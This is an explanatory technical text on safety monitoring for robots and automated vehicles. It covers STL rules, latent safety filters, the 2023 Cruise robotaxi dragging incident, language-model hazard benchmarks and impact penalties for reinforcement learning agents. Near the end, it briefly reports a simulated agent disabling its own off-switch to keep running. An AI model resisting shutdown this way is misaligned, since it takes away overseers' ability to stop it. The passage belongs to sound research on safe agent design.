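The prediction scores gave little indication of this behaviour. Kim and colleagues measured how well each model predicted safety 16 steps ahead using the F₁ score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of safe outcomes the model recognised with the share of its safety predictions that were correct. The colour-only model scored 0.927, and the model with infrared scored 0.967.

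### How much a colour image tells about temperature

A better warning comes from mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Let Y be the safety label of a moment, safe or unsafe, and let X be the image. If a share p of all moments is unsafe, the uncertainty about Y before anyone looks at the image is its entropy,

H(Y) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

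For p = 10%, H(Y) is about 0.47 bits. H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains once the image is known, so the mutual information is I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X). Dividing it by H(Y) gives a normalised value between 0, when the image contains no information about safety, and 1, when safety can always be determined from the image.

In the wax task, Kim and colleagues estimated this value at 0.221 for colour images, 0.801 for infrared and 0.853 for both together. A colour image removed about a fifth of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, and an infrared image removed about four fifths.

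Plain accuracy hides this gap because only about 10% of the wax samples were unsafe. A program that always answers "safe" is right about 90% of the time, but it misses every overheated pan and has a mutual information of zero. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe samples, is only 50%. The measures also differ on the same images from the simulated hot plate.

| Images | Normalised mutual information | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
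|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.182 | 86.4% | 73.8% |
| Infrared | 0.909 | 98.2% | 96.6% |
| Both | 0.903 | 98.1% | 97.6% |

Colour is only somewhat less accurate than infrared, but it carries a fifth as much mutual information. The slight drop from 0.909 to 0.903 is an estimation error, since adding a second image cannot remove information that the first one provides.

The estimates are lower bounds. Kim and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the encoder's summary of each image and measured how much uncertainty its answers removed, so a better classifier might remove more. The wax labels were computed from the infrared images, so the true value for infrared should be 1 or very close to it, but the estimate was 0.801. The true value for colour may also be higher than the estimated 0.221. The wax estimates used 40 recordings, only four of which were left for the final evaluation.

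A designer can use this measure to choose signals before writing a formula. They attach a thermometer for a series of trials, label each moment with the true temperature and compare the candidate signals. No formula over a signal can carry more information about the harm than the signal itself. Because the estimate is a lower bound, a low value is a good reason to look for another sensor but does not prove the signal is useless.

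A high value can also be misleading because it is an average over the recorded trials. If a dangerous situation occurs once in ten thousand moments and looks exactly like a safe one, the average barely changes.

When the value is low, the designer also needs to know whether the camera missed the information or the encoder discarded it. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) prove a version of the equal-readings argument for latent states, and add that a second encoder can recover only what the observation contains. They simulated a ball moving through a maze with a block that was visible in the camera images, and compared 600 pairs of scenes in which moving the block turned a safe action into an unsafe one. A filter that used the planner's latent state distinguished none of the pairs, while one that used a separate encoder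 trained on safety labels distinguished 86%. When both filters were set to let through about 2% of unsafe actions, the one with the separate encoder refused 16% of safe actions and the other refused 30%.

A new encoder was enough for the ball, without a new sensor, but no encoder would help with wax whose colour does not change with its temperature.

### Using infrared only during training

Infrared cameras add cost, so Kim and colleagues wanted to know whether a robot could do without one after training. Their third filter received only colour images, but during training its decoder had to reconstruct the infrared images as well. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, 2025) also uses information available only in training to make a learned policy safer.

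With this repair, the filter successfully lifted the pan in all 20 trials. But its encoder's normalised mutual information was only 0.15, no better than the ordinary colour filter's, because reconstructing infrared images during training does not add temperature information to the colour images used at run time.

The model's predictions of consequences improved. Its F₁ score for safety 16 steps ahead was 0.943, close to the 0.986 of the model that received infrared. Kim and colleagues could not determine whether the improvement came from a better latent state or from better predictions of how it changes. Either way, the model could learn from the recordings that a lifted pan is less likely to overheat than one left on the plate. This holds at every temperature, so the fallback policy can act on it without an estimate of the wax's temperature.

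The timing was still poor. This filter took over at 67.4 °C on average, 3.5 °C lower than the filter with infrared, and its takeover temperature varied almost three times as much from trial to trial. If the task were to warm the wax to 70 °C, the robot would often lift it too soon. An STL monitor that estimated T from this model's latent state would have the same problem, so the designer could not rely on its verdict on T ≤ 72, even though they could rely on the robot to lift the wax.

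Keeping a thermal camera on the robot gives the policy better information. In *Safe-Night VLA*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked a robot arm to pick up either the hot (about 60 °C) or the cold (about 20 °C) one of two identical water bottles. In normal light and without a safety filter, the policy succeeded in 32% of 50 trials with a colour camera and in 78% when it also had a low-cost thermal camera. Some failures came from collisions or bad grasps rather than from choosing the wrong bottle, so these figures do not measure recognition alone.

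Their safety filter, however, used only the positions of the arm and of known obstacles. The policy received thermal images, but the filter's constraint did not include temperature, so the filter would have let the robot press a hot bottle against someone's hand if the motion stayed clear of those obstacles. A designer could not simply add T ≤ 72 to the constraint, because Yu and colleagues did not calibrate the thermal camera, and its false-colour images showed which things were warmer than others but not their exact temperatures. They also note that ordinary glass largely blocks the infrared light such cameras use, so a glass lid would hide the wax from the camera.

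### A bottle that may contain rice

In another experiment by Kim and colleagues, a robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either filled with rice or empty. More than five grains on the table counted as a spill, so the matching formula is G(n ≤ 5), where n is the number of grains on the table. A colour camera can show spilled grains, but before a spill, a full bottle looks like an empty one. The rice task therefore has a prediction gap, like the tank with a moisture sensor on the floor, whereas the wax task has an estimation gap, because colour images do not show whether the wax is too hot now.

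The robot's task policy generated about a second of motion at a time. A world model predicted the probability of a spill at each step of that motion, and if any of these probabilities reached a threshold, the arm stopped and held still. One version of the model received only colour images, and the other also received touch sensor readings.

The two versions scored almost the same on recorded data, with F₁ scores of 0.988 and 0.991, and disagreed on less than 1% of the samples. When they disagreed, the version with touch was right about 75% of the time, and 39% of the disagreements were spills that the colour-only version had classified as safe. Kim and colleagues also tilted a full bottle 50 times. For many of the motions that caused a spill, the colour-only version predicted a lower probability of spilling than the version with touch did.

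They corrected for this by changing the threshold with a method called conformal calibration. It uses known spills to choose a threshold at which the filter should miss no more than a set share of new ones, in this case 12%. With 50 recorded spills, the threshold is the sixth-lowest spill probability that the model assigned to them. If new pours come from the same conditions as the recorded ones, a new spill has at most a 6 in 51 chance, or about 11.8%, of receiving a lower probability and passing the filter. A different bottle or a finer grain could break that guarantee.

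The thresholds were 2% for the colour-only filter and 24% for the filter with touch. Kim and colleagues then ran each filter 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one.

| Filter | Poured from the full bottle | Poured from the empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both filters let through 7 of 50 spills, which is consistent with the 12% target. The colour-only filter also stopped 82% of the harmless motions with an empty bottle, almost the same as the 86% it stopped with a full one. This is close to what the equal-readings argument predicts, and calibration only sets how often the filter stops both kinds of motion. The touch sensor let the robot tilt an empty bottle in most trials, although the filter using it still stopped 40% of them unnecessarily.

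A spill rate of 14% may be tolerable for rice but would be far too high for boiling water. A stricter target would push the colour-only threshold below 2%, so the robot would rarely tilt any bottle.

Kim and colleagues say that they chose tasks in which they could control precisely what each model observed. They knew that heat and the contents of the bottle were the missing quantities, and had an infrared camera and a touch sensor to compare against. Missing information is harder to detect in a more complex setting, such as a busy kitchen. Their measure can show that a latent state lacks information about safety, but they leave open how best to supply it. They also say that robots with only a colour camera need more general solutions than their two repairs.

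Watching for prediction errors is one candidate. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a latent safety filter that becomes more cautious when its world model's predictions are wrong. This helps when the error shows in the images. If the model predicts that the wax will look unchanged for the next minute, and it does, the prediction error is zero, even if the wax has heated from 65 °C to 75 °C.

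## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a woman, stopped, and then moved off again, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. Unlike the robot with the pan of wax, which had no heat sensor, this car had a camera that recorded the woman's lower legs throughout, but its software failed to locate a person in those images.

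The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The fullest account is a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and filed with a California regulator. It includes a heavily redacted technical annex by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merges the timelines in the two documents and advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

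No public source shows Cruise using an STL monitor. The verdicts below are calculations of what a published STL rule would have decided.

### What the car detected

The woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver had just started side by side on a green light. Times in the table count from the moment the Cruise car first touched her.

| Time (s) | Event |
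|---|---|
| −38.3 | The Cruise car detects the woman and starts tracking her as a pedestrian |
| −7.9 to −5.3 | She walks across the Cruise car's lane while it accelerates from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane, in front of the Nissan |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph; the Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car loses track of her, and from now on classifies her only intermittently |
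| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.55 m before the point of contact |
| −0.3 | The car classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | The car sends braking and steering commands because something occupies the road ahead |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

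The car had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them. But its planner checked only whether either path would cross the car's own path, so the car did not slow down.

Exponent calculated that the Cruise car could have avoided the pedestrian completely by requesting braking at −0.78 s, when she landed. The car sent the request about half a second later. Exponent also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted when the Nissan hit her, but this is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures. When the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car was about 23 m from where it later struck her. At 0.44 g, its average deceleration after it struck her, it would have needed little more than 7 m to stop, plus a short distance for the brakes to respond.

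### Why the car pulled over

The car detected that it had hit something. Its software then chose a response based on what it had hit and which side of the car had made contact. For this purpose it treated everything other than a vehicle or similarly large object as a pedestrian, so its trouble classifying the woman did not affect the choice.

The software got the pedestrian's position wrong. To locate an impact, it used the object's last tracked position. Just before contact, the car's body hid most of her from its lidars, the laser sensors that measure distance. They could detect only one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the car was supposed to pull over into the outermost lane.

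The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane. The software therefore did not accept the position as a stopping place, and the car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping.

Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a minimal risk condition. Koopman notes that this means only a stable, stopped state, not necessarily the lowest possible risk. Here the car had already stopped, and it dragged an injured person along the road when it moved again. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, and the car carried out the manoeuvre as designed, but based on a wrong description of the collision.

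The car eventually stopped because the woman's body affected how its wheels turned. At 3.8 s a wheel spun because her body resisted the car's motion, and by 5.8 s the rotation of the left rear wheel no longer matched the others. The software classified this as a loss of driving ability and stopped the car, still without having detected a person. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 m).

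### A safe-distance rule written in STL

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for automated driving, designed so that a car that obeys them never causes an accident. Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019), in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, translated two of them into STL. The simpler one concerns a car b driving behind another car f in the same direction. The distance between them must be greater than

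d_min = max(0, v_b ρ + ½a_acc ρ² + (v_b + a_acc ρ)²/(2a_min) − v_f²/(2a_max)).

v_b and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the response time of the rear car. The formula assumes the worst permitted behaviour. The rear car accelerates at a_acc during the response time, then brakes at only a_min, while the front car brakes at a_max. Hekmatnejad and colleagues set ρ to 0.5 s, a_acc to 5.5 m/s², a_min to 4 m/s² and a_max to 10 m/s².

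Let S be the predicate that the distance exceeds d_min. The rule is

G((S ∧ ○¬S) → ○P),

where P stands for

S R_[0,ρ) (a_b ≤ a_acc ∧ a_f ≥ −a_max) ∧ S R_[ρ,∞) (a_b ≤ −a_min ∧ a_f ≥ −a_max).

The symbol ○ means "at the next sample", and a_b and a_f are the accelerations of the two cars. R is the "release" operator, which requires the condition to its right to hold until S becomes true. The formula means that whenever the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car may accelerate by at most a_acc for the next half second, and must then brake at a_min or harder until the distance is safe again. Throughout, the front car must not brake harder than a_max.

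Hekmatnejad and colleagues ran their rules on 29 recordings of real motorway traffic. About 6% of the monitored trajectories violated the combined rule for distances ahead and to the side, and about 12% did after the researchers added a clause for situations that begin unsafe. They chose recordings of ordinary traffic because data from automated cars usually lack the true positions of the surrounding vehicles. Their monitor therefore had better information about other road users than a monitor on a moving robotaxi would. Later work, including *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), has used the same safe distance to define danger.

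### The rule before, at and after the impact

Hekmatnejad and colleagues wrote the rule for pairs of vehicles. To apply it here, let f be the nearest road user of any kind in the Cruise car's lane, and suppose the software reports a distance of 100 m when the lane is empty. A person crossing the lane or lying in it has v_f = 0. The next table uses the true positions, as far as the published figures allow.

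| Time (s) | True distance | d_min | What the rule requires | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5.3 | At least 17 m | 13.4 m | Nothing | Accelerated |
| −0.78 | 6.55 m | 19.9 m | Limited acceleration for half a second | Sped up slightly |
| −0.28 | 2.4 m | 20.9 m | Braking at 4 m/s² or more | Had not begun to brake |
| 0 | 0 m | 20.1 m | Braking at 4 m/s² or more | Began to brake hard |
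| 1.83 | 0 m | 1.6 m | Braking at 4 m/s² or more | Moved off |

The first row is an estimate. The car travelled about 17 m between the moment the woman left its lane and the moment the Nissan hit her, and it still had not reached her. She was therefore more than 17 m ahead when she left the lane, at least 3 m more than d_min, so the rule permitted the car to speed up towards someone on a crosswalk. Koopman notes that California's vehicle code requires drivers to slow down in that situation. The verdict depends heavily on the response time ρ. With ρ = 2 s, which Hekmatnejad and colleagues also tried, d_min at that moment would be about 59 m.

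When the woman lands in the lane, S becomes false and the rule takes effect. The car violates it half a second later, at −0.28 s, because it has not started to brake. But obeying the rule would not have prevented the collision. A car that held its speed for the permitted half second and then braked at 4 m/s² would have hit her at about 15.5 mph instead of 18.6 mph.

The rule is less useful during the pull-over. With the pedestrian under the car, the distance stays at zero, so the rule still requires braking at 4 m/s², which a stationary car cannot do. The rule is therefore violated even if the car correctly stays where it is, just as it is if the car drags her along, although the robustness falls when the car accelerates. A designer would have to add an exception for a car that has stopped.

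The full rule requires even less. Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only when the distances ahead and to the side are both too short, and the required response depends on which became too short last. The distance ahead was already too short when the woman came in from the side, so the full rule requires a sideways response. Hekmatnejad and colleagues note that a car with no sideways motion then has nothing further to do. The Cruise car could therefore have satisfied the rule while driving straight on without braking.

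### The same rule with the positions the car had

On the road, the monitor would have received the car's own tracks instead of true positions. The car last classified the woman correctly at −0.3 s. If the software then dropped her from its list of road users, the lane would count as empty and the distance would jump to 100 m. That would make S true, and S is the condition that ends the requirement to brake. The monitor therefore cannot distinguish losing track of a person 2.5 m ahead from the danger having passed.

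On the published times, the duty to brake would have started at −0.28 s, just after the last correct classification, and the monitor would have reported no violation at any point. A brief violation before the impact is possible, because the times are rounded and the tracking was already intermittent. The monitor would certainly have reported no violation during the pull-over. Exponent states that after contact the car neither classified nor tracked the woman or her legs. With no road user ahead in its data, the rule held for all seven seconds from when the car moved off to its final stop.

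A designer could write the monitor's rule to cover anything that occupies the road, instead of tracked road users. This would have helped before the impact, since the car braked for occupied space it could not identify, but not afterwards, because a measurement of the road ahead does not include the space under the car.

RSS also has a rule requiring caution where the view is blocked, as when a parked car may hide a child. Hekmatnejad and colleagues did not translate this rule. It would be the natural one for a blind area that the car itself creates, but someone would first have to define a signal for what may be hidden there.

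### What the recall changed

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise acknowledged that the department acted partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging in a meeting the morning after the collision. The following month, Cruise recalled the collision detection software in all 950 units.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes the defect as pulling over when the car should have remained stationary, which could happen after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. According to the report, the car "would have remained stationary" on 2 October with the remedy, a software update. The report does not explain how the update achieves this and mentions no new sensor or way of detecting a person under the car, so the recall is evidence of a changed response but not of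 better detection.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), an earlier version of the filing, estimates that the old software would have led to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, there would be one such collision every 15 weeks at the higher rate, or every three years at the lower. Cruise's fleet had driven a little over five million miles, so the company could easily have tested for years without seeing one.

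### Rules that do not need to locate the person

The car could have stayed put without knowing where the woman was, because it knew that it had hit something. Let c change from 0 to 1 when the car detects a collision, and return to 0 only when a person has checked that it is safe to move. Let a be the car's forward acceleration. The rule

G(c ≤ 0.5 ∨ a ≤ 0)

allows the car to brake after a collision but not to speed up. The car satisfies it until 1.83 s and violates it on moving off, and a shield would have blocked that movement. Both signals were available on the night, and neither the side-impact error nor the mistake in the map affects them.

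Koopman recommends that a robotaxi wait briefly for remote assistance after any collision. This would leave a stationary car in a traffic lane after every minor bump. Cruise had already been criticised for robotaxis that blocked streets, and Koopman suggests this may have influenced its design. But the wait could have been short, because remote operators connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still pulling over. One of them saw on a slightly delayed video that the woman had been flung onto the bonnet.

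A rule about wheel slip would have been a poorer substitute because the wheel spun at 3.8 s, two seconds after the car had moved off. The rule could have shortened the dragging but not prevented it.

The collision rule does not protect someone who gets under the car without being hit. In October 2025 a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco killed a cat that had gone under it. If an animal or a small child crawls beneath a parked car, c is still 0 and the car may drive away. Koopman's recommendation that it should be clear where every vulnerable road user is before the car moves also covers this case, because it includes anyone who may be underneath.

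One way to write that down is to let n be the number of people and animals that the car tracked to within 3 m of its body and then lost. The rule G(n ≤ 0.5 ∨ a ≤ 0) then keeps the car from pulling away until each of them has reappeared. It would have held the Cruise car in place, because the car last classified the woman correctly when she was about 2.5 m ahead.

A taxi could not use this rule unchanged. Passengers also disappear next to the car when they get in, so the software would have to subtract them, perhaps using door sensors and a cabin camera. If it subtracted one passenger too many, n would be 0 with somebody still under the car. The count would also leave out an animal that the car never tracked, and detecting it would take a sensor that covers the space under the floor.

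## Carried and moved objects that cause harm later

A robot arm carries a cup of water across a desk and passes 30 cm above an open laptop. The arm bumps into nothing and nobody stands nearby, so the rules about speed, distance and contact force all hold, but a small spill could ruin the laptop. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a shield that keeps the cup out of the space above the laptop but lets a dry sponge through. The shield uses control barrier functions instead of an STL monitor, but its main constraint is easy to write as an STL formula.

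### From an object's name to a forbidden region

Brunke and colleagues turn the contents of a room into constraints in four steps:

1. A camera records 50 to 200 colour and depth images of the scene. Software finds the objects, builds a cloud of three-dimensional points for each and gives it the closest label from a list of categories.
2. A language model, GPT-4o, receives the name of the held object and of one object in the scene. It answers whether a spatial relationship such as "above", "under" or "around" is unsafe for that pair. The software asks several times and keeps the majority answer. It also asks whether the robot should be cautious near the object and whether it may rotate what it holds.
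3. For the answer "laptop, above", software copies the laptop's points, moves the copy up beyond the robot's reach and fits a smooth surface around both. The surface encloses a column of space above the laptop.
4. While the arm moves, the shield searches 45 times a second for the joint velocities closest to the commanded ones that keep the gripper out of every such region.

The surface is a superquadric, a shape between an ellipsoid and a box. A simple one has the equation g = 1, with

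g = (x/a)⁴ + (y/b)⁴ + (z/c)⁴.

Here x, y and z give the gripper's position relative to the centre of the region, and a, b and c are the region's half-widths. The value of g is below 1 inside the region, so the rule is G_[0,60](g ≥ 1).

If the half-widths are 0.25, 0.2 and 1 m and the gripper is at (0.2, 0.1, 0.3), g is about 0.48, which violates the rule with a robustness of −0.52. If the gripper is ten centimetres further out, at (0.3, 0.1, 0.3), g is about 2.14 and the rule holds.

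The shield also limits how fast g may fall. With h = g − 1, it requires ḣ ≥ −α(h). In one demonstration, α(h) was h² for normal motion and h²/4 for cautious motion. Under these limits, the gripper at the second position could move towards the laptop at up to 4.7 cm/s in normal motion, or 1.2 cm/s in cautious motion.

The formula has no variable for water, so it forbids a location instead of a spill, just as the wrist formula limits distance and speed instead of forbidding a blow. The shield doesn't strictly forbid tilting the cup either. Brunke and colleagues penalized rotation in the search because a strict limit might have left the arm with no permitted command. The penalty reduced the median rotation speed by 75%, but the cup can still tip.

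### What the zero violations mean

In the main tests, people steered the arm by remote control, five times for each combination of scene and held object. The table gives the average share of time steps that violated at least one constraint, for six of the eight combinations.

| Scene | Held object | No filter | Collision filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11% | 0% | 0% |
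| Books | Cup of water | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Cup of water | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Lit candle | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Lit candle | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Knife | 49% | 31% | 0% |

The zeros show that the shield enforced the constraints it received. If GPT-4o had failed to mention a hazard, carrying the cup over it would not have counted as a violation.

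Brunke and colleagues tested the language model separately on more than 50 constraints with known answers. When they asked for all the constraints of a scene at once, the model found 78% of the real ones, and only 29% of its answers were correct. When they asked about one pair at a time, it found 99%, and 60% of its answers were correct. For every 100 real constraints, the second method misses about one and adds about 66 unnecessary ones. They had adjusted the prompt until it performed well on these data, so the model may do worse in an unfamiliar kitchen.

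They also ran the shield on learned policies in a real kitchen, where it stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised spray can on a stove. A can on a cold stove does no harm until someone turns the stove on, perhaps hours later. The shield can prevent this harm without predicting when the stove will be turned on, because it keeps the can off the stove.

This works only while the map is correct. Brunke and colleagues assumed that nothing moves except what the robot moves, and left changing scenes to future work. If someone slides the laptop half a metre, the forbidden column stays where it was. The cup can then pass directly over the keyboard while g remains above 1.

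### How well models recognise physical hazards

In 2009, roboticists said they could not build Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics into a machine because the laws are in English. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) cites this remark and argues that language models have removed the obstacle. It also introduces ASIMOV, a set of tests that measure how well such models understand physical safety.

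Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) present ASIMOV-2.0, the second version of Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* They based its scenarios on injury reports from American hospitals and had five people label each scenario. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to identify the most likely injury, rate its severity and assess how a proposed action would change the risk.

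| Task | Result for models of September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Name the most likely injury, from text | 92.3% correct, the average of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Judge whether the risk is severe | 88.7% correct, the average of the same three |
| Say how an action changes the risk | 74% correct for top models |
| Judge the severity after the action | 66% correct for top models |
| Point only to objects that the robot's stated limits allow | 38.6% to 75% violations, depending on the model |

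The third task is the closest to deciding whether a robot may put a mug on the edge of a shelf. A score of 74% is well above the 38% that a model would get by always answering "no change", but about one answer in four is still wrong.

Scores also fell when the models watched videos instead of reading descriptions, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated the last moment at which someone could have prevented the injury with an average error of 0.75 seconds, which is longer than the half second a mug takes to fall 1.2 m.

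Training can reduce some of these weaknesses. Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on 200 more images with written reasoning about the robot's limits, and it then had fewer violations than any of the major models.

Newer models probably do better. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's new model beats its predecessor and other leading models at obeying physical limits and detecting people, though this is the company's own comparison. On another test, the model located key events in videos with an average error of 0.96 seconds. In July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a further benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model that directs a robot refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

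Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. Deciding where a robot may carry boiling water seems to be safety-critical in this sense.

### The mug on the edge of the shelf

A formula also has a limit in time, its horizon hor(φ), which follows from the structure of the formula:

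- hor(f(x) ≥ c) = 0
- hor(¬φ) = hor(φ)
- hor(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) = hor(φ₁ ∨ φ₂) = max(hor(φ₁), hor(φ₂))
- hor(G_[a,b] φ) = hor(F_[a,b] φ) = b + hor(φ)
- hor(φ₁ U_[a,b] φ₂) = b + max(hor(φ₁), hor(φ₂))

Let w be the downward speed of a mug in metres per second. A designer who wants to stop a robot from dropping the mug writes G_[0,60](w ≤ 1), which has a horizon of 60 s. At 20 s the robot sets the mug gently on a shelf, with its base 1 cm from the edge. The mug stays still, so the formula is true at 60 s, and nothing later can change that. At 300 s someone slams a door, and the mug falls 60 cm and hits a seated person's head at 3.4 m/s.

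The signal w records this fall. A monitor that starts a new copy of the formula every second would report a violation at 300 s, because every copy started from 240 s onwards includes that moment. But by then the mug is already falling. The robot could have prevented the harm most easily at 20 s, by keeping its gripper closed.

A shield can act at 20 s only if the formula has a longer horizon and the shield has a forecast. Suppose random knocks hard enough to tip the mug hit the shelf once every two hours on average.

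| Formula | Time between release and the end of the window | Chance that the mug falls in that time |
|---|---|---|
| G_[0,60](w ≤ 1) | 40 seconds | 0.6% |
| G_[0,300](w ≤ 1) | 280 seconds | 3.8% |
| G_[0,7200](w ≤ 1) | About 2 hours | 63% |
| G_[0,28800](w ≤ 1) | About 8 hours | 98% |

A shield that blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of violating the formula would let the robot leave the mug there under the first formula but not under the others. This calculation assumes one knock every two hours, and a robot that has just arrived in a house has no good estimate of that rate. If the shield has to guard against every possible event instead of using probabilities, it would forbid leaving the mug almost anywhere in the house over eight hours, since someone could knock it off the middle of a table too.

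A longer horizon also increases the number of objects to track. A robot that puts down 200 objects in a ten-hour day releases one every three minutes. With a one-minute horizon, it rarely has to track more than one at a time. With a five-minute horizon it has to track one or two, and with an eight-hour horizon about 160, most of them out of its camera's view. If the software reports w = 0 for a mug that is out of view, the formula still holds with a margin of 1 after the mug has hit someone. People also move objects, and if a guest clumsily caused harm with one, the formula would count it as the robot's violation.

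Designers can avoid most of this by constraining how the robot leaves an object. Let r be 1 once the robot has released the mug and 0 before, and let e be the distance in metres from the mug's base to the edge of the shelf. The rule

G_[0,60](r ≤ 0.5 ∨ e ≥ 0.05)

requires a clearance of 5 cm. At 20 s the mug has e = 0.01, so the robustness drops to −0.04, and a shield that predicts the effect of opening the gripper can block it. The horizon is still a minute, but that is enough, because the dangerous position exists from the moment of release.

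The rule covers only mugs near edges. The designer needs separate rules for the spray can on the stove, a toy on the stairs, and a box in front of a fire exit. A language model could propose such rules, with error rates like those above, but nobody can be sure the list is complete.

### Penalising side effects without listing them

Some researchers have tried to discourage unwanted changes in general, so that nobody has to write a rule for each one. They work with reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to maximise a reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty βd from the agent's reward at each step, where β sets its weight and

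d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

S is the set of all possible states, s is the current state and s′ is a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing in the last step. R(s; y) measures how easily the agent can get from s to y, from 0 (impossible) to 1. So d is the average loss of access to other states, and gains in access do not offset losses.

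Suppose a mug can be in five states: on the table, in the cupboard, in the sink, on the edge of the shelf, or broken. The robot can bring about all five while the mug is whole, but only the broken state once it breaks. The penalty for breaking the mug is therefore (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/5 = 0.8, even though no rule mentions mugs.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalty in small simulated grid worlds. In one, a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, and a slightly longer route pushes it to a place from which the agent can retrieve it. An agent without a penalty took the short route. Agents with the relative reachability penalty took the longer one and achieved almost the best possible score. An older penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, failed because it reached its maximum on both routes. Even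 on the longer route, the agent ended up on the other side of the box and could not restore the exact original arrangement.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced a related method called attainable utility preservation (AUP). It gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalises any change in how well the agent could pursue them:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

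Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less, that the agent could collect under goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R is its ordinary reward and λ sets how cautious it is.

Turner and colleagues tested agents in five simulated worlds, using 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. An ordinary agent pushed a crate into a corner in one world and bumped into a walking person in another. An AUP agent that planned with a perfect model achieved the best outcome in all five. An agent with an earlier version of relative reachability failed in two. In one, it rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to break, because its baseline was a world in which it had never acted. In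 a later comparison, Krakovna and colleagues found that both the AUP and relative reachability penalties avoid this when the baseline changes only the agent's last action.

### Delay and missing variables in impact penalties

Delayed harm was also a problem in one of the worlds that Turner and colleagues used. The agent there shuts down after two steps unless it disables an off-switch, and the best behaviour is to leave the switch alone. An AUP agent without a planning model disabled it. This kept it running indefinitely, which should have carried a penalty of about 250 for an auxiliary goal of staying on. The actual penalty was 1, because Q is calculated as if the agent will take the best possible actions later. If the agent did nothing now, it could still disable the switch in the next step, so disabling it now seemed to change very little.

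A mug on the edge of a shelf poses the same problem. The robot could pick it up again a second later, so putting it there removes almost no options. The usual remedy is to simulate what happens if the robot does nothing after the action. Turner and colleagues simulated up to the ninth step. Krakovna and colleagues added up all later steps with decreasing weights.

If the weight falls by 1% per second, everything from the 280th second onwards makes up 0.99²⁸⁰, or about 6%, of the total. The penalty for the mug that falls at 300 s is then about 0.05 (0.8 × 0.06), compared with 0.8 for breaking it immediately. Even this small penalty requires a model that predicts the fall.

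Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes and any coffee in it spills, so an agent that drives properly but spills the coffee is not penalized for the spill.

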